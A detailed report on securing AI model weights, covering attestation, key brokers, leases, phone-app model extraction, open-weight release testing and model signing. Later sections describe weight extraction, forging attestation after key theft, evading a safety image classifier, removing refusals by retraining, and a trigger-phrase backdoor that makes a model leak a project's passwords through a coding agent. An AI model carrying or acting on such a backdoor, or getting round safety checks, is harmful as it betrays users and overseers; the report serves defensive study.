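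Since the developer builds the whole virtual machine, it can include filters that block dangerous requests. The customer can't remove them without changing the software's measurements and losing access to the key, which is an advantage over delivering readable files. But NVIDIA promises customers that the developer will not see their questions or the model's answers, and the operator's logs don't contain them either, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*. A customer could spend weeks looking for a way around the filters, or collect millions of answers to train a competing model, and the developer would probably never know. A built-in limit on requests would help, though it would annoy customers who chose local equipment partly to avoid paying per request.

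The design also leaves a gap in its protection against the infrastructure's owner. NVIDIA calls theft by the owner the biggest risk for a model's developer, but its *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, which the owner is in the best position to carry out. It also excludes a compromised administrator of the key-release system, which this design puts in the customer's building. If the hospital's staff can edit the release rules, they can in effect give themselves Alder's key.

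### What the manifest adds

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that lets a developer decide when and where its weights can be decrypted after delivery. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a preview specification for software developers, a Python toolkit and a public set of tests.

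The developer signs off the conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, refers to "agreed-upon conditions", so in practice the developer would presumably negotiate them with the customer first. For Alder's hospital, they might look like this (the entries are invented and do not follow OPAQUE's format):

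| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weights | Model 5.1, identified by the hash of its file |
| Program | Alder's inference program, release 5.1.3, identified by its measurement |
| Processor | The one CPU that Alder installed, with current firmware |
| GPU | Attestation required, with memory protection switched on |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A known flaw in the hardware or program; a serious breach of contract |

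Conditions like these need a signature because someone at the hospital could otherwise add a second server to the file, or change the year.

A key broker, the service that controls release of the key, applies the conditions each time the program starts. The exchange works much like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The program first requests a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once. The attestation evidence must include this value so that nobody can reuse an old report. The evidence covers the CPU and, if the conditions require it, the GPU. The broker also checks whether the certificates behind the signatures have been revoked. If any check fails, it doesn't send the key.

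Siddique says existing products protect "the customer from the model", whereas WCM protects "the model from the customer". This overstates the difference, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic already aimed to protect both sides. WCM's more useful contribution would be a common format. A developer could write its conditions in the same format for customers on several brands of hardware, and a customer could compare two developers' conditions before buying.

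### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The cloud tests suggest the software can work with real attestation from both AMD and Intel CPUs. They didn't cover a customer's own server room, where the owner can open the machine. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, although both builds could contain the same bugs.

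Anyone can run the 91 public tests, and all of them pass, but they cover much less than the hardware trials, according to Help Net Security. They check the protocol's logic using made-up certificates in place of the chip manufacturers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A broker that accepted a GPU report with a forged signature could therefore still pass. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. In a real delivery, Alder would control the broker and the hospital would own the machine running the program, and the protocol is meant to work without either trusting the other.

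A developer would have to repeat the hardware test on the type of machine it plans to deliver. It should also consider that OPAQUE is a vendor and stands to gain if developers start delivering models this way. The company's June announcement, OPAQUE (2026), promotes a confidential-computing platform that runs in clouds and on customers' premises. To its credit, OPAQUE points users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

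### When the licence ends on a connected server

Help Net Security reports that a developer using WCM can withdraw access if conditions change, but it doesn't explain how this would affect a model that is already running. Suppose the hospital's licence runs out on 31 December and the broker refuses all requests from the next day. The encrypted copies on the hospital's disks and backup tapes are useless without the key. But the program that started in November already has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need the broker again until it restarts, so the hospital could keep the model running by leaving the server on.

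The usual remedy for this sort of problem is a lease. The program receives permission for a limited time, requests renewal before it expires, and erases the key and the weights from memory if the renewal doesn't come. The hospital can't remove this rule, because a changed program would fail attestation. It could try to slow the clock, so the program needs a source of time that the server's operator can't alter.

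The lease length is a compromise between stopping a withdrawn model quickly and keeping customers' models running through a broker outage. If a lease lasts *L* hours and the program renews it every *r* hours, a withdrawn model can run for up to *L* more hours, and a broker outage can stop a paying customer's model after *L* − *r* hours.

| Length of lease | Renewal | Longest use after withdrawal | Shortest outage that could stop the model |
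|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days |

For a hospital, the middle row or something longer seems about right. A planned expiry is easier than a sudden withdrawal, because Alder knows the date in advance and can make the last lease end on it. The program should also warn the staff and finish any work in progress. DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, recommends in slides about attestation in hospitals repeating the check between procedures and defining a safe fallback, so that the software doesn't stop abruptly while a patient is in a scanner.

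### The same licence without a network

Now suppose Alder has delivered the model to a defence ministry whose server is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. The server can't reach Alder's broker, so the ministry needs a key service on its own premises, as in NVIDIA's design. Alder loads the key into this service in advance, along with a rule that the key expires on 31 December.

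The local service can enforce that expiry date only if its clock is correct. Someone who controls the building may be able to set the clock back, or restore a backup of the whole service made before that date. A hardware security module with its own protected clock and a counter that only goes up makes both attacks much harder.

Early withdrawal is a bigger problem. If Alder discovers in June that the ministry is breaking the contract, it can sign a message that cancels the key, but somebody at the ministry has to carry the message inside and may choose not to. Alder can solve this by making the permission lapse unless it is renewed. Suppose a courier brings a signed renewal on a drive every 60 days, and each renewal lasts 90 days. Alder can then withdraw the model by not sending the courier, and the model will stop within 90 days. A delivery can be up to 30 days late without interrupting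 the ministry's use of the model.

Ninety days is a long time if the developer is withdrawing the model because it helps people make weapons. A shorter lease would require more visits, which aren't possible at some sites, such as a submarine on patrol. Before delivering a model to such a site, the developer has to decide whether it could accept the model running there for months after deciding to withdraw it. Better key management won't help much if the developer couldn't accept that.

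### After a customer extracts a hardware key

Finally, suppose a customer uses an attack like TEE.fail to extract the key that signs attestation reports. The customer can now answer the broker's challenge with a report that describes Alder's approved program, while running a program that saves whatever it receives. Because the challenge is fresh, the signature is valid and nobody has revoked the certificate, the broker sends the decryption key. The customer then decrypts the weights onto an ordinary disk.

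Help Net Security calls this limit "sharp", because a valid signature can't show whether the hardware or a thief produced it. The log may not reveal the false request either. If the customer makes it during a normal restart, Alder sees one launch of the right program on the right machine.

Revocation still helps somewhat once Alder learns of the extraction. The broker can reject that processor's certificate, which stops the customer from getting the key to the next version of the model, as long as Alder encrypts each version with a new key. The broker can also refuse every processor of the same type until the manufacturer has dealt with the flaw, although this cuts off honest customers too. But the readable copy of version 5.1 runs on any suitable machine without a lease or any contact with the broker, so Alder can't withdraw it, just as Mistral couldn't withdraw the copy that its customer's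 employee leaked.

Leases don't solve this, because the customer's own program would ignore them. The remaining options are physical protection like that at Brandt's plant, or delivering only a model that the developer can accept losing.

### What the contract has to cover

Attestation can enforce only part of the agreement, although NVIDIA calls it "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". It can enforce the clauses on which machine may run the model, with which software and until when. Alder doesn't see what the hospital does with the model, so clauses that limit its use to patient notes or forbid training a competing model on its answers depend on the hospital's honesty, inspections and the courts.

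An audit clause should let Alder inspect the server and compare it with the key service's records. In NVIDIA's design, those records include a key ID, a request ID and the version of the rules in force. They leave out prompts and answers, so Alder can read them without seeing patient data. The comparison could reveal a second server or a launch that the hospital can't explain. At an air-gapped site, the clause must also give Alder's inspector the right to enter, which a defence ministry may not grant to a foreigner.

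It makes sense for the contract to require the return of a server or drive that belongs to Alder. For the weights, it should require deletion, because giving back a file doesn't remove the copies. Encryption makes most of this easy. If Alder destroys the only key to the hospital's copy, nobody has to search for old backup tapes. The hospital would still have to certify that it never made a readable copy. The certificate is useful mainly because a false one would make a later lawsuit easier to win.

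Fine-tuning complicates deletion. If the hospital has trained the delivered model further on its own records, the new weights may contain traces of its patients' data as well as most of Alder's work. Neither side should want the other to keep them. The contract should specify whose key protects the fine-tuned version and require both sides to destroy it at the end unless they agree otherwise.

Liability is limited in practice. Suppose the hospital pays $3 million a year, the contract limits damages to a year's fees, and the model cost $100 million to train. The most Alder could recover would be 3 percent of the training cost. Alder could ask for unlimited liability, but many hospitals would refuse, and one that agreed might not have the money. Alder would also have to prove whose copy leaked, perhaps with a watermark, and a foreign government might ignore the judgment. Liability still gives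 a hospital a good reason to watch its own staff, but it gives little protection against a customer who set out to steal the model.

### The customer's objections

The customer will probably worry most about the key service. A hospital may have bought a delivered model partly to avoid depending on somebody else's servers, but the model stops if Alder's broker is offline for 18 hours. Alder might also go bankrupt, raise its prices when the contract is renewed, or receive an order from its government to cut off foreign customers. The last possibility is serious for a ministry that wanted the model on its own soil to keep it out of another state's reach.

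An escrow agent could reduce some of these risks. Alder would deposit a copy of the key with an independent company, preferably one in the customer's country. That company would take over the broker's job if Alder collapsed or stopped the service without a valid reason. Like Alder's own broker, the agent should release the key only to attested hardware, so that the customer can keep using the model without obtaining a readable copy. Alder would then have to trust one more organisation with the key.

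Customers also have to run a sealed program that they can't fully inspect. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, everyone who relies on the program can read its source code. NVIDIA's design lets the developer keep both its source code and its weights secret. It explicitly doesn't protect the customer against a malicious virtual machine from the developer, or against a program that records the customer's data in its own logs. The hospital's best defence is to have its network firewall let the virtual machine communicate only with approved hospital computers and the key service, which would leave a hidden function far fewer ways to send patient notes to Alder. The hospital should also check the traffic to the key service.

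Ordinary maintenance could cause more trouble than malicious acts. Attestation rejects unexpected firmware, so if a technician installs a routine security update before Alder has approved it, the model may not start again. Waiting leaves a known flaw on the server until Alder approves the update, so the contract should set a deadline for Alder to test and approve such updates. Customers will also need skilled staff. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 84 percent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation, and 75 percent said that a lack of skills held them back.

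Better engineering can remove some of these complaints, but not the conflict over withdrawal. Alder wants to be able to stop the model against the customer's wishes, and a ministry that plans to rely on the model in a crisis wants to be sure nobody can stop it. They can bargain over the length of the lease and the choice of escrow agent. A ministry that can't accept that an outsider could switch off the model would probably do better with an open-weight model, even a less capable one.

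## Models shipped inside phone apps: what large-scale studies found

A developer who puts a model in a phone app sends it to millions of strangers, any of whom can examine the app on a phone they own. When the customer is a hospital, the developer knows who has the model, can negotiate inspections of the server and can sue over a leak. Developers accept the greater risk with apps because a model on the phone works without a connection, responds quickly and keeps photos and messages private. Researchers can check thousands of apps because they are easy to obtain, which isn't possible with hospital servers.

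### The first large count

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of whether apps protect their models. The researchers downloaded 46,753 Android apps, taking new and trending ones from Google Play and recently updated ones from two Chinese stores. Their software looked for machine-learning code and model files, then tested whether the files were encrypted. Encrypted data looks almost perfectly random, so they set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 bits of randomness per byte, out of a possible 8. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

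| Store | Apps examined | Apps with models | Share of those with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41 percent) did not protect them at all. Anyone could extract a model from one of those apps by downloading and unpacking it. The count is approximate because the detection software missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps in a test.

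The difference between the stores is probably due largely to developers' tools, since developers seem to encrypt models mainly when their supplier makes it easy. Many Chinese apps used models from SenseTime, a company that sells ready-made face recognition. More than 79 percent of the apps built on its framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20 percent of apps using Google's TensorFlow.

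### How many encrypted models the researchers recovered

A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, just as a server does, and here the possible thief owns the phone. Sun and colleagues tried to recover readable models from 82 apps that appeared to use encryption, allowing two hours for each. They couldn't get the relevant feature to run in most of them, in some cases because the app demanded a local bank account. It ran in 29 apps, and they recovered models from 18 of those, or 62 percent. (The paper prints 66 percent, which later papers repeat.)

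This success rate is not a reliable estimate for all encrypted models. The researchers favoured widely used models and apps that were easy to operate, which may have raised it. But they deliberately kept their tools simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably have recovered some of the other 11.

Recovering a model from one app also affects apps that weren't tested, because developers often buy the same model. A thief can take a shared model from whichever app protects it least. The 18 recovered models affected 347 apps that used the same models and protection. One encrypted SenseTime model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps.

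Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for better hardware.

### Has protection improved?

Developers have better tools now, but there is little sign that most use them. *NeuroDeX*, a 2025 paper on recovering models from compiled programs, still quotes the figures from 2020. It also reports that DeMistify, an automated tool, extracted models from apps and got 82.73 percent of them to run.

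*THEMIS* (2025) provides some indirect evidence of how well apps protect their models. Its tool watermarks a model that is already inside an app, which requires reading and rewriting the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, reports that the tool worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps. Some of the failures came from decryption code that the tool didn't recognise or from defences against repackaging an app. Most of these apps evidently had no encryption or anti-repackaging defence strong enough to stop the tool.

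Even Apple leaves many of its own models readable. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles, nearly all from Apple's operating systems, counting copies on different devices separately. They found readable weights in 368 and recognised no encryption in any of the formats. Apple seals the part of the system that holds many of these models, which makes them hard to alter but doesn't hide them. It presumably sees little reason to hide some models, such as one that predicts when a phone will finish charging.

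Secrecy matters more for a model used as a safeguard, because an attacker wants to learn what the model misses. The training cost is a minor concern by comparison. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), who work at the company Skyld AI, describe in *Breaking SafetyCore* how they extracted the model that an Android service uses to detect sensitive images, and then evaded detection.

Models stored on phones are far more valuable now that they include language models. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found 1,883 models, averaging 0.45 megabytes, in 334 of the 2,907 iPhone apps they studied. Apple now runs a model with 20 billion parameters on recent iPhones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026). The same model runs on Macs, where Simon (2026) studied it from the outside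 for *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*. Simon didn't test whether the weights were readable because Apple's licence bars reverse engineering, though the licence is unlikely to stop a thief.

Other language models on phones have public weights. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and that its developer compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, small enough for an iPhone. It is more than 8,000 times the size of the average model in the 2022 apps.

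Many apps avoid the problem by using a language model on a server, but then they have to control who can use it. *LM-Scout* (2025) found that 127 of 181 Android apps with language models did not restrict access properly, so an outsider could use the model at the developer's expense. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented this.

### How Apple encrypts an app's model

Apple introduced encryption for Core ML, its system for running models on its devices, in 2020. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) explains the procedure:

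1. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, stores it and sends the developer a copy.
2. Xcode converts the model into the form that runs on the device and encrypts it with the key.
3. The encrypted model reaches the phone inside the app or as a separate download.
4. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely.
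5. The system decrypts the model into memory. The file in storage stays encrypted.

Encryption is optional. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, a developer turns it on for a built-in model with a setting in Xcode, and the app then loads the model much like any other. The first load needs a network connection, which is the main inconvenience.

Apple, the developer and every phone that has loaded the model therefore hold a usable key. The developer encrypts the model once for everybody, so every phone needs the same key. Once a phone has the key, it never has to fetch it again, so the scheme has no equivalent of the leases that would let Alder withdraw a model from a hospital.

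Apple promises to protect models at rest and in transit. This stops someone who unpacks the app or copies the file from storage, which was enough to take a model from 41 percent of the apps in the 2020 study. Apple doesn't claim to stop a phone's owner who has taken full control of it, though the protection makes the task harder. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, found that FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key, and that Apple has heavily disguised the code involved. Pastuszak did not get the key, but ran an encrypted model on chosen inputs through the app it came with. Someone who only wants to use the model, or to train an imitation on its answers, may not need the weights.

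The cipher is AES-128, which meets RAND's SL1 but falls short of the 256-bit keys in SL2. The shorter key hardly matters here, because an attacker would attack the phone long before trying to guess the key.

Samsung's Knox system sends the key from a hardware security module to a small trusted program on the phone. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, this keeps other companies' apps from reading the model. An app the developer has approved can still query the model without limit, so the developer has to choose those apps carefully.

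### Protecting only part of a model

Phones also have trusted execution environments (TEEs), usually based on Arm TrustZone. Running a whole model inside one would keep all of it unreadable from outside, but older designs had little protected memory and poor access to the phone's faster processors. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times. More than half of the machine-learning apps in the 2020 study used the graphics processor, so their developers would have noticed the slowdown.

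Researchers have proposed running only the most sensitive part of a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the rest outside it. A thief who can't read the whole model has to imitate it from its outputs, which usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate copy.

But the part left outside still contains much of what the model learned. *Amulet* (2025) makes this criticism of DarkneTZ, an early design that protects some layers and leaves the others exposed. Suppose Alder adapts a public image model with ten layers of equal size to recognise skin diseases, and hides two of the layers. A thief can read the other eight, which hold 80 percent of the weights. The thief can also download the public versions of the two hidden layers, which are probably similar to Alder's, and may need only a little training to make up the difference.

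Disguising the exposed weights doesn't necessarily solve this. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on language models that recovered disguised weights by comparing them with the weights of the public model they came from. An attacker already knows more about a private model when more of it comes from a public one.

The survey also gives results for several newer designs. One of them, *TZ-LLM* (2025), runs an entire language model in protected hardware.

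| Design | What it protects | Reported protection | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 0.002% of the weights | Accuracy falls to 10% without them | Needs trusted storage and a step to restore the weights |
| TensorShield | The groups of weights it judges critical | Close to that of a full TEE | Up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE methods |
| ArrowCloak | Weights disguised before they go to the graphics processor | 6.5 times better than before | 46% overhead compared with the same split undisguised |
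| *TZ-LLM* | The whole language model | Covers weights and working data, even if the operating system is compromised | First token 5–28% later; later tokens 1–5% slower |

Authorised users of NNSplitter get the original model's performance back. The exposed part is 10 percent accurate as it stands, but a thief with some training data might be able to repair it. In a model with a billion weights, the design hides only 20,000.

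TZ-LLM looks more promising because it leaves no readable part of the model outside the TEE for an attacker to compare with a public one. It avoids most of the slowdown seen in earlier systems by giving the protected software access to the phone's AI accelerator. But Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted way for app developers to run models in TEEs without extra work. They also found that research has concentrated on image models, so there is less evidence about how well defences work for language models.

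### Is encrypting an app's model worthwhile?

The case against encryption is that the phone's owner has everything needed to decrypt the model, and one person who extracts it can give copies to everyone else. If one owner in a million succeeds, about ten people will extract the model from an app installed on 10 million phones.

Still, stealing an encrypted model takes skill and time, not just the ability to unpack a file. Huang and colleagues call model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and file formats. Sun and colleagues failed to extract 11 of the 29 models they got running.

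At the researchers' limit of two hours per app, 82 apps would take 164 hours, or about nine hours for each of the 18 models recovered. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $900 per model, not counting the time to build the tools. Face++, which sells face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. At those prices, encryption of the kind tested in 2020 would not deter a dishonest competitor. Some competitors may not have needed to decrypt anything, since Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps sharing one licence.

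A competitor could make a flower classifier from a public model in an afternoon, though, and would have little reason to spend $900 stealing one. Encryption therefore works best for the models least worth stealing, probably including most of the small models in apps. Turning it on is still sensible when the platform makes it this easy, but a developer who would be seriously harmed by losing a model should keep it on a server. A bank that checks faces on the phone should also assume that criminals have the model, and add a check elsewhere.

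### What carries over to large models on servers

The recovery rates don't apply to Alder's models because they describe small models on devices that the attacker controlled. The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues list was 20 megabytes, a fifty-thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model. An attacker who wants a hosted model doesn't start with a copy. A customer with a delivered model does, and so is more like a phone owner, but Alder has 40 customer sites rather than 10 million and knows who runs each one.

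Encryption's weakness against whoever controls the machine does carry over, and so does the danger of giving many people the same model. Giving each hospital its own key doesn't remove that danger, because every copy decrypts to the same model.

The problem with partial protection could also arise on a server, especially if the developer built its model from an open-weight one, as Mistral did with the model that leaked. But developers have less reason to risk partial protection on a server, since current server hardware can protect the whole model, often with a slowdown of a few percent.

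## Publishing the weights: what open release ends and what it leaves to protect

A developer who ships an unencrypted model in an app on ten million phones has more or less published it. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI deliberately published two models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

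OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives mostly practical reasons for the release. Some organisations want to run a model on their own premises to protect their data, and smaller ones may lack the budget for a proprietary model. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) adds a political reason. The company calls AI models a form of soft power and hopes that governments will build on American ones. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* suggests that competition from China was a motive, and reports that OpenAI had postponed the release in July over safety concerns.

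### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of safety when strangers can retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI instead retrained it for harm to see how dangerous it could become.

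They imagined a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars for computing and could collect specialist data, but could not train such a model from scratch. Training the original model took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so this attacker lacks expertise at least as much as money.

A short extra round of training brought the model's refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. OpenAI then trained one specialised version on biology questions and web searches, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares their results with those of humans and of o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time.

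| Test | Point of comparison | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 63%, the score of a strong PhD expert | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, the human average | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42%, the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4%, the score of a strong expert | Below |
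| Professional hacking challenges, 12 tries each | o3 | 3 percentage points lower |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without help | None | No network completed |

OpenAI tested whether the model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version without being retrained.

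The hacking result looks fairly solid for the time. Specialised training barely helped, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools. The biology result is more borderline. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 already beat the expert scores on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the one about published procedures. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended heavily on the model being poor at finding laboratory errors.

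Three outside reviewers (METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and counts eight of its own as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine. The changes included a new test of laboratory errors that the model could not have seen online.

The review was useful but narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published its criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

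### Kimi K3, a year later

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to customers in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that within three days, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company had stopped taking new subscriptions. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so more people can use K3 than Moonshot's servers could support.

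British and American government institutes tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the promised release of the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for the previous best open model, GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

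K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot published the weights anyway, along with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss after training it to be as dangerous as possible, while the institutes describe no such training for K3. The difference may not matter much for hacking, where extra training did little for gpt-oss, but it could matter a great deal for biology. The institutes assessed only hacking. However, they don't sell K3, and they published their results before its weights came out.

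K3's licence is also stricter than Apache 2.0. TechInformed reports that certain businesses offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement can bring in revenue from companies that obey contracts, but it does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

### What the developer can no longer do

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the secrecy of that version. Rules on protecting weights usually exempt published ones for this reason. Meta's experience with LLaMA shows that a takedown achieves little once people have made copies.

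The developer also loses most of its control over how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned accounts that had used its hosted model in ways that could support biological weapons development. If the same people had run an open model on their own hardware, its developer could not have seen their requests or closed their accounts.

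Suppose Alder publishes a model and learns six months later that it gives effective advice on poisoning a water supply. Alder can upload a safer version and delete the old one from its page. Careful users will switch if they hear about the problem, but anyone who wants the advice will keep the old file. Alder can still update its own hosted copy, and cloud companies that offer the model can monitor their customers, but these controls no longer cover every copy.

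### What still needs protecting

OpenAI did not publish the versions of gpt-oss that it had retrained for harm. The biology version is the more sensitive one, because OpenAI believes assembling some of its training data took more expertise than a novice has. A thief would not have to do that work, so the model needs the same protection as any other secret model.

The same is true of the developer's next model and other unreleased versions. Earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, also deserve protection, although their value varies. The theft of a copy saved before Alder trained its model to refuse harmful requests is dangerous if Alder has published nothing. Once Alder has published the model, that copy gives an attacker less, because the attacker can remove the refusals from the public version.

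Alder also has to protect the published files from tampering. Someone who takes over its account on a download site could replace the model with an altered one, and thousands of users might install it before anyone noticed. Encryption would not help, since users need readable files. They need a way to check that the model they download is really Alder's.

### How to sign a model

A hash is enough to detect a change, but only if the user gets the right hash. An attacker who replaces the model on Alder's page can replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. Alder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, while everyone else uses the public key to check. The procedure would go like this:

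1. Alder computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and any code, and writes the names and hashes in a list.
2. It computes a hash of the list and sends this to the hardware security module that holds its private key.
3. The module computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and returns it.
4. Alder uploads the files, the list and the signature. It publishes the public key somewhere else, such as its own website.
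5. A user downloads everything, hashes each file and compares the results with the list.
6. The user checks the signature on the list with Alder's public key, and installs the model only if everything matches.

In RSA, an older signature method, the arithmetic is simple enough to try with tiny numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key be 7, and the hash be 4. Alder signs by raising the hash to the power of the private key and taking the remainder after division by 33:

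4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. The user raises it to the power of 3, the public number:

16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

That matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the model and the hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker has to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Trial and error works with a number as small as 33, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which the search was supposed to be hopeless without the private key.

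The discoveries of December 2026 make that less certain, because they may affect both RSA and elliptic curves. Forged signatures are a concern for an open model, but recorded downloads are not, because they contain nothing secret. A developer can add a post-quantum signature to a published model without changing the weights, and it would be wise to do so before the details of the new attacks come out.

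Hashing all of gpt-oss-120b to check it takes about 33 seconds, assuming a speed of 2 gigabytes per second. The weak point is the private key, because a thief who gets it can sign a tampered model as Alder. Alder would then have to announce that the key is no longer valid, and users would have to notice the announcement.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the guidance is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

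It makes sense to verify a model's source before testing it, because if the model came from an impostor, the test results apply to the wrong file. The guidance also calls for companies to watch for new variants and newly reported flaws. Because retraining a model can take longer than an attacker needs to act, the guidance recommends controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and human oversight.

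On 1 December the two companies followed this with Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for testing models and reducing any risks found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

### What a valid signature doesn't show

A signature shows that somebody with Alder's private key approved an exact set of files, not that the model is safe or honest. If an insider altered the weights before Alder signed them, or Alder unknowingly used poisoned training data, the signature would still be valid. Help Net Security cites a warning from the security company F5 Labs that most developers of open models don't disclose their training data, so users can't check it for poisoning.

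Many users also want a version that the original developer never signed, such as one compressed to fit a smaller machine or trained for a special task. Whoever made the changes can sign the new version and record which original it came from, but users then have to trust that person as well.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how this trust can be exploited. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the company trained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off, into a small open model from Alibaba. The company then ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. The model worked normally until the phrase appeared, then sent the project's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The experiment cost less than $50.

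The backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the phrase, and the model behaved correctly in all 50 tests without it. Fifty tests could miss occasional misbehavior, since a model that misbehaved 5 percent of the time would still pass all of them about once in 13 attempts. Even so, this model would probably have passed an ordinary quality check. ProjectDiscovery built and tested the backdoor itself, and its tests do not show how many such models are in circulation.

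Comparing the altered model's hash with that of Alibaba's original would have exposed the change at once, and would expose much smaller changes too. Help Net Security describes a separate experiment, BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. But comparing hashes doesn't help someone who deliberately downloads a modified model, because its hash is supposed to differ from the original's.

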